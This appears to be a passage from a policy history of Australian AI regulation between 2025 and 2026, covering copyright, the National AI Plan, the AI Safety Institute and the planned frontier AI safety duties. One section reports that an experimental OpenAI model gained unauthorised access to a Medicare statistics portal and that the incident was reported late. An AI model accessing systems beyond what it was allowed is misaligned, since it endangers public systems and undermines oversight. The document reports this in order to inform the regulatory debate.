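On 18 August, the day before the roundtable, Ayres told the technology conference that the government would take its time over the coming months and develop "an Australian approach". He said regulation required precision and had to deal with individual harms. The Greens senator David Shoebridge had said at the same event that abandoning Husic's work was "incredibly dangerous". Ayres said he had not read the comments (Watson, 2025, *Senator Tim Ayres promises 'resilience' as Australia shapes AI path*). He was more definite about copyright, saying the government had no plans to change the law "in either direction".

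### What the roundtable settled

The discussion of AI covered the government's own use of it. Middleton (2026) wrote in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* that Steven Kennedy, head of the prime minister's department, told participants that officials had at first tried to stop public servants from using their own AI accounts for work.

After 29 hours of talks, Chalmers announced the results at a second *Press conference, Canberra* (2025) on 21 August. One of the ten "reform directions" was to make AI a national priority, and another was better regulation, which he described as cutting the clutter. Ayres would speed up a national AI plan, already due by the end of the year, and work out principles for data centres. Business groups and unions broadly agreed on several recommendations from a government study of AI and skills.

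Participants at the roundtable did not agree on an AI Act. Chalmers said the government would do a gap analysis to see whether existing legislation could meet its objectives "or whether it requires one overarching bill". He did not give a deadline or say who would do the work, and his summary of the AI discussion did not mention the mandatory guardrails. The government had not ruled out an AI Act, but the guardrails would now have to wait for the gap analysis, as the Commission had recommended.

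Chalmers also wanted regulators to find a "more effective balance between growth and risk". He said they had sent him and the finance minister hundreds of ideas for better regulation and less red tape. If Australia relied on existing laws, many of the same regulators would have to police AI.

Riley, in *News Wrap*, criticised the review for apparently continuing two years of work under Husic that had already led to the guardrails proposal. Chalmers did not address this at the press conference. The Business Council had come closest to a reply in June, when it said that nobody had yet done the review properly. Both were partly right, because Husic's department had identified the general weaknesses of existing law, but several reviews of particular laws were unfinished.

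The roundtable also produced a reported "breakthrough" between Sally McManus, the ACTU's secretary, and Damian Kassabgi, the Tech Council's chief executive. Riley, relying on the *Australian Financial Review*, wrote that they had found common ground on giving workers a say over AI and on paying for copyrighted content, but that details had yet to emerge. MEAA went much further, declaring in *Big Tech agreement to 'Stop Creative Theft' a win* that the technology industry had "agreed to stop the theft". Chalmers said only that people had moved "a little bit closer together" and did not yet have a unanimous view. Chalmers's account is the safest to rely on, because neither of the others came with published terms binding an AI company to pay anyone.

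### The copyright exception fails

In October 2025 the attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception, saying the government would "not be entertaining" one, according to Bird & Bird's *3 Key Takeaways from Australia's Latest AI Copyright Law Reform Announcement*. Mallesons' *Creators first?* (2025) reported that her copyright reference group turned to other options, including a system of paid collective licences. Under such a system, an organisation can license the work of the many creators it represents, so a developer does not have to negotiate with each one.

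This let creators keep a right but did not guarantee that they would be paid. MEAA's *Copyright protections a first step in protecting workers from AI theft* called for dedicated legislation to follow. By July 2026 creators were worried that the exception might return, according to a news report that the Nelson Meers Foundation reposted as *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws*. That month Albanese again rejected calls to weaken copyright law, as CBA Newsroom's *PM says 'world-first' AI standards to become law within a year* (2026) reported.

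### How much the lobbying mattered

Business had plenty of access to ministers. Chalmers said on 6 August that he had engaged with 75 chief executives and senior business leaders that fortnight, and that the Tech Council would attend his meeting with investors that day. Sakkal reported that Charlton was due to visit the United States the following week to meet executives from OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The Business Council of Australia's *Joint press conference with BCA, ACCI, AI Group, COSBOA* (2025) shows that four business groups had seats at the roundtable. The ACTU also attended, and another minister praised its "terrifically thoughtful role" in a speech published by Treasury (2025). None of these sources shows what anyone told ministers privately about the guardrails.

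| Request | Who made it | Position at the end of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Review existing laws before passing an AI law | Business groups | Chalmers agreed |
| Copyright exception for AI training | Business groups | Rowland refused |
| AI Act | Unions and creators' groups | No announced decision |
| Agreement with workers before employers introduce AI | Unions | No commitment |

Business got the review it wanted, but the Productivity Commission had also asked for one. The Commission had already argued in a 2024 paper that existing laws dealt adequately with many of AI's harms, which it called "old wine in new bottles", so its view did not depend on the 2025 lobbying. Chalmers discussed the issues in the Commission's interim report with its chair, Danielle Wood, on 5 and 6 August. He would not commit to a gap analysis on 6 August but promised one on 21 August. The Commission therefore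 has the best-documented claim to have influenced that decision, although the Business Council had asked for a review earlier.

The broader change of direction began before either of them made their case in 2025. Cabinet chose productivity as its priority soon after the election, and Ayres urged Australia to "lean in" to AI on 3 June, a week before Albanese announced the roundtable. Lobbying may have strengthened that preference, but there is no public evidence that it created it. The roundtable seems to have changed little, because Sakkal's sources had described the retreat eight days before it met.

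Copyright is the clearest evidence that ministers were not simply doing what business wanted. The report reposted by the Nelson Meers Foundation attributes Rowland's decision to the creative sector's furious reaction to the Commission. That may explain why she ruled the exception out so firmly, but Chalmers had already said, only a day after the Commission published its report, that there were no plans to weaken copyright. The creators' request was also easier to grant, because they wanted the government to leave an existing law alone, whereas supporters of the guardrails needed it to write a new one.

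## From the National AI Plan to binding rules for frontier AI, September 2025 to December 2026

When the roundtable ended in August 2025, the mandatory guardrails were on hold pending a gap analysis with no deadline. Within four months the government had dropped them, along with much of what Husic had set up around them.

The voluntary guardrails lost their role first. On 21 October 2025 the industry department published its Guidance for AI Adoption, which sets out six practices, including making someone accountable for an AI system from start to finish and managing risks specific to AI. According to MLex's *New guidance to help businesses adopt AI responsibly, Australian government says* (2025), one version was for organisations just starting to use AI and another for governance and technical specialists. Having six practices instead of ten guardrails does not by itself make the advice weaker,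 but the new guidance no longer closely matched the proposed mandatory guardrails, as the Voluntary AI Safety Standard had. A company that followed the earlier standard was also preparing for a future law. By December the government was basing its new tools for business on the six practices, and the safety chapter of its National AI Plan did not mention the ten guardrails.

The government also abandoned plans for a permanent AI advisory body to build on the work of the temporary AI Expert Group, which had advised on the guardrails. The 2024–25 budget had set aside $21.6 million for this body and the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI. The department told the Liberal senator Jane Hume that appointments would not proceed, according to SmartCompany's *Australia's Planned AI Advisory Body Has Been Scrapped* (2025). Ayres's spokesperson said a "more dynamic and responsible approach"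 had superseded the proposal, and that ministers would still consult experts when needed. This left ministers to decide when to seek advice and from whom. The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, called the decision a "kick in the teeth" for business, which had also expected a voice on the body.

### Existing laws as the foundation

Ayres released the National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Its chapter *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that "established laws remain the foundation for addressing and mitigating AI-related risks". Each regulator would remain responsible for AI harms in its own field. The government promised targeted laws where needed, and said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if bad actors or broader harms called for more regulation. The chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails or explain why the government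 rejected them.

The plan also does not contain the gap analysis that Chalmers had promised in August. The department listed reviews of consumer law, healthcare and medical device software, but none that covered the whole economy. It described the healthcare review as still under way, although the health department had published the final report in July, as the Australian Government (2026) later noted in its response to the 2024 Senate inquiry. From then on, regulators would report gaps in the law as they found them. The Productivity Commission had wanted the reviews finished before the government returned to the guardrails, but the government dropped the guardrails without waiting for the results.

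Regulators would report those gaps to a new AI Safety Institute. Ayres and Charlton had announced it the previous month in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, giving safety campaigners one of the two things they had requested in May. The government provided $29.8 million over four years, followed by $7.9 million a year. The institute would test the most capable models, watch for harms to the public, and share what it learned with ministers and regulators. If it found that a new model was unusually good at writing scam messages, for example, it could warn the regulators responsible for scams. The Australian Government said the institute "will not be a regulator", and it could not order the developer to fix the model or delay its release.

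On the evening of the launch, in *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, ABC 7.30*, Ferguson asked Ayres whether the institute would have its own powers. He said that "right now" it would advise, and that agencies needing more powers would get them. So the plan's protection against new harms depended on how quickly the government would change the law after the institute or a regulator found a problem.

### Why the government dropped the guardrails

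Ferguson also asked what had persuaded the government that Australians were safe without the stricter rules it had once proposed. Ayres called the plan the "safest option" and said ministers had worked through a process while watching how other governments responded, but he did not say what they had learned from it.

Ayres gave a more specific reason the same day in *Interview with Kieran Gilbert, Sky News*. He denied that the government was going easy on AI companies to avoid scaring off investment, and argued that an "omnibus" law would blur which agency was accountable for which harm. If a criminal uses AI to run a financial scam, for instance, the regulator already responsible for scams should know that it has to handle the case. This is a reasonable objection to an AI Act with its own regulator, but not to the department's most modest option, which was to add the guardrails to existing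 laws.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources has released some drafts of the plan from November 2025 under freedom of information law, but the released pages do not explain why the government dropped the guardrails. The readable passages mostly concern workers and unions. In one draft the government would consult workers about AI, and a later draft added the word "meaningful". On 27 November, five days before the launch, an adviser to Ayres was still waiting for final edits from the offices of the prime minister and the employment minister, Amanda Rishworth. The subject line of another email mentions "Regulatory Mapping documents", which may have been part of the promised gap analysis, but the release includes nothing from them. The department deleted most of the text under a provision that covers material irrelevant to the request, so the full drafts may still explain the decision.

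In June 2026, Husic told the ABC programme *Four Corners* that the government had put AI regulation in the "too hard" basket and "blinked in the face of Donald Trump", ABC News reported. He cited Trump and Elon Musk's earlier criticism of Australia over its social media laws, and the Trump administration's treatment of Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online safety. He thought ministers had decided to "duck that fight".

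Husic was a minister during the first months of Trump's term, so he was in a position to know about the early worries. However, he left the ministry nearly seven months before the government released the plan and could not have taken part in the final decision. The plan gives his account some indirect support, because it records an agreement to develop a technology deal with the United States that would cover AI. Working on that deal gave the government a reason to avoid a dispute with Washington, but this does not prove that it dropped the guardrails for that reason.

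Ayres told *Four Corners* that the change had nothing to do with the Trump administration. He pointed mainly to Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 as evidence that the government would regulate large technology companies when it thought this was in the national interest. Albanese had announced the ban in September 2024, before Trump won the election. The ban therefore shows that ministers would keep a policy that American technology companies disliked, but it is weaker evidence that they would start a new one after Trump returned to office.

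Ayres also said he was "yet to be persuaded" that an act developed in 2026 would be adequate for 2027, let alone 2030. This is a good argument against writing technical details into an act, but a weaker one against the guardrails, because most of them were general duties, such as testing a system and keeping records, that would still make sense for new models. The argument also applies to the existing laws that Ayres preferred. Santow, whose institute had criticised the Productivity Commission's proposed pause, told the programme that Australia's privacy law was "dangerously out of date" and largely predated the internet.

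### Mandatory standards for data centres

In mid-July 2026, a few weeks after Ayres questioned the value of an act developed that year, Prime Minister Albanese gave a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. He promised mandatory Australian Standards for AI and said he aimed to bring the legislation to parliament early in 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of policy.

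Most of the detail concerned large data centres, which house the computers used to train and run AI models. In March the government had published its expectations of data centre developers, and Albanese now wanted to make them law. Data centres would have to pay for their grid connections, put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. Albanese also promised that no company could train AI on Australian books, music, art or news without the creators having control, including over the price.

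Opponents of an AI Act had doubted that Australia could do much about foreign companies. Albanese argued that those companies needed Australian land and energy, so the country had bargaining power if it used it before they built. In April, Microsoft had already announced a $25 billion investment in Australia, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had signed a non-binding agreement with the government that covered energy supply.

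Albanese also set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate the design of the standards, while Ayres and Charlton kept working on the policy. In December Ayres had denied that fear of losing investment was the main reason for relying on existing laws, but Albanese now said openly that he did not want to legislate for every possible risk, because that could mean "missing out on investment altogether".

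That afternoon, Patricia Karvelas of the ABC asked Ayres whether Husic had been right, since the government was now following his approach. In *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing*, Ayres did not answer yes or no. He replied that Albanese had announced standards for large data centres, and he described the government's work since mid-2025 as a "steady workmanlike process". He credited Husic with work on the National AI Centre but did not mention the guardrails. This was a fair distinction at the time, because rules about electricity and water have little in common with duties to test high-risk AI. When Karvelas asked whether the new law would give workers a say over AI, Ayres said that industrial relations law already dealt with that.

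The following week Ayres, Leigh and Charlton were among the ministers who announced a set of AI safety priorities. Fraser (2026) listed five: a digital duty of care for online services, a second round of privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks such as pricing based on surveillance, and rules for the government's own automated decisions. By April, the government had already committed to the duty of care and privacy reform. All five extended the National AI Plan's approach of dealing with harms one area at a time. In late August Albanese took the national standards to state and territory leaders, according to MLex's *Australian prime minister wants AI investment that maintains social license* (2026).

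### The Medicare incident and the rapid review

In September 2026 OpenAI told the government that one of its experimental models had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal in June. Albanese said he did not believe the model had accessed any personal information, and Marles described the effect on government systems as minor.

The slow reporting became as much of a problem as the access itself. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI sent its notice to a public mailbox on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported that staff checked that mailbox only once a day. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, then took five more days to pass the notice to the government's cyber security centre. A reporting duty on AI companies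 could have addressed OpenAI's delay, but not the delay at Services Australia.

The prime minister's department (PM&C) led a rapid review with help from the cyber security agencies and the new AI Safety Institute. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference* of 24 September, the review was to assess whether existing laws, penalties and arrangements for sharing information were fit for purpose. It was a gap analysis of one serious kind of harm, and the department published its recommendations in less than seven weeks. That speed is some evidence that the quick review Davis and colleagues had proposed in 2025 was feasible.

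The government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, but several committed it only to considering a measure. These measures included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a set time, and an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. Misaligned behaviour means a model doing something its developer did not intend or authorise. Other recommendations concerned the government's own defences, including training staff and reducing the number of systems that outsiders can reach from the internet.

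On the same day, Albanese went further than the review. He announced that the planned legislation would also impose safety and security duties on all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and that a new AI safety regulator would enforce them with significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Four months earlier, Ayres had described the same legislation as setting standards for large data centres.

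*Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists six duties for companies. They would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, identify and reduce major risks from their models, and report cyber security incidents to the government. They would also have to allow independent assessment of their models, publish and maintain a safety framework, and respond as standards change. The last duty partly answers Ayres's objection that an act would soon be out of date, since the government could update the standards without writing a new act each time.

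The Medicare incident helps explain why the security duty covers development. OpenAI was using the model internally for training and evaluation and had not released it, so a law that applied only when a company put a product on the market would not have covered the incident.

Albanese called Australia a "first mover", although the EU AI Act already imposed duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain. She wanted companies to train models in Australia for this reason, and named copyright licensing as the main barrier.

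The new regulator will not exist until parliament passes the law. The government had not set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). On 21 November, Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, still expected the bill in early 2027 and reported that the government had not yet specified the penalties.

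### The 2024 and 2026 schemes compared

| | Mandatory guardrails, 2024 | Frontier AI duties, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Developers of the most advanced models operating in Australia |
| Harms targeted | Harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, and to groups and society | Safety and security risks from frontier models, including cyber incidents |
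| What is required | Ten duties, including testing, human oversight, telling people about AI decisions and letting them challenge the results | Six duties, including security controls, independent evaluation and incident reporting |
| Who enforces | Existing regulators or a new one, depending on the legal route | A new AI safety regulator, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute |

Several duties proposed in 2024 have returned in some form for frontier companies, which would have to manage risks, secure their systems and let someone outside the company assess their models. The 2026 scheme is stricter on assessment, because in 2024 the department left open whether developers could assess themselves. The duty to report incidents rapidly to the government has no clear equivalent among the ten guardrails. The six duties do not include the 2024 proposal to make developers disclose the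 training of large, potentially dangerous models.

The government has also not settled exactly which models to cover, a question the department left open in 2024. The 2026 scheme applies to developers of the "most technologically advanced" models, but how advanced a model must be is still undecided. The scheme is also limited to companies operating in Australia, which leaves a gap because a model run entirely overseas can still reach an Australian website.

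The largest change is the removal of the duties on businesses that use AI. Under the 2026 scheme, a retailer that uses software to rank job applicants would not have to tell them about it or let them challenge the result. The company that made the tool would not have to test it for bias before selling it. If the tool ran on one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI would have to let outsiders evaluate that model, but those evaluators would have no particular reason to check the finished tool for bias. The 2025 argument about jurisdiction would suggest almost the opposite arrangement, because the retailer is in Australia and most frontier developers are not.

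A separate change to privacy law will help applicants a little from 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions that could significantly affect people. An applicant who reads the retailer's policy could then learn that it uses such software, but the change does not require the retailer to tell her that it ranked her low or to let her challenge the ranking.
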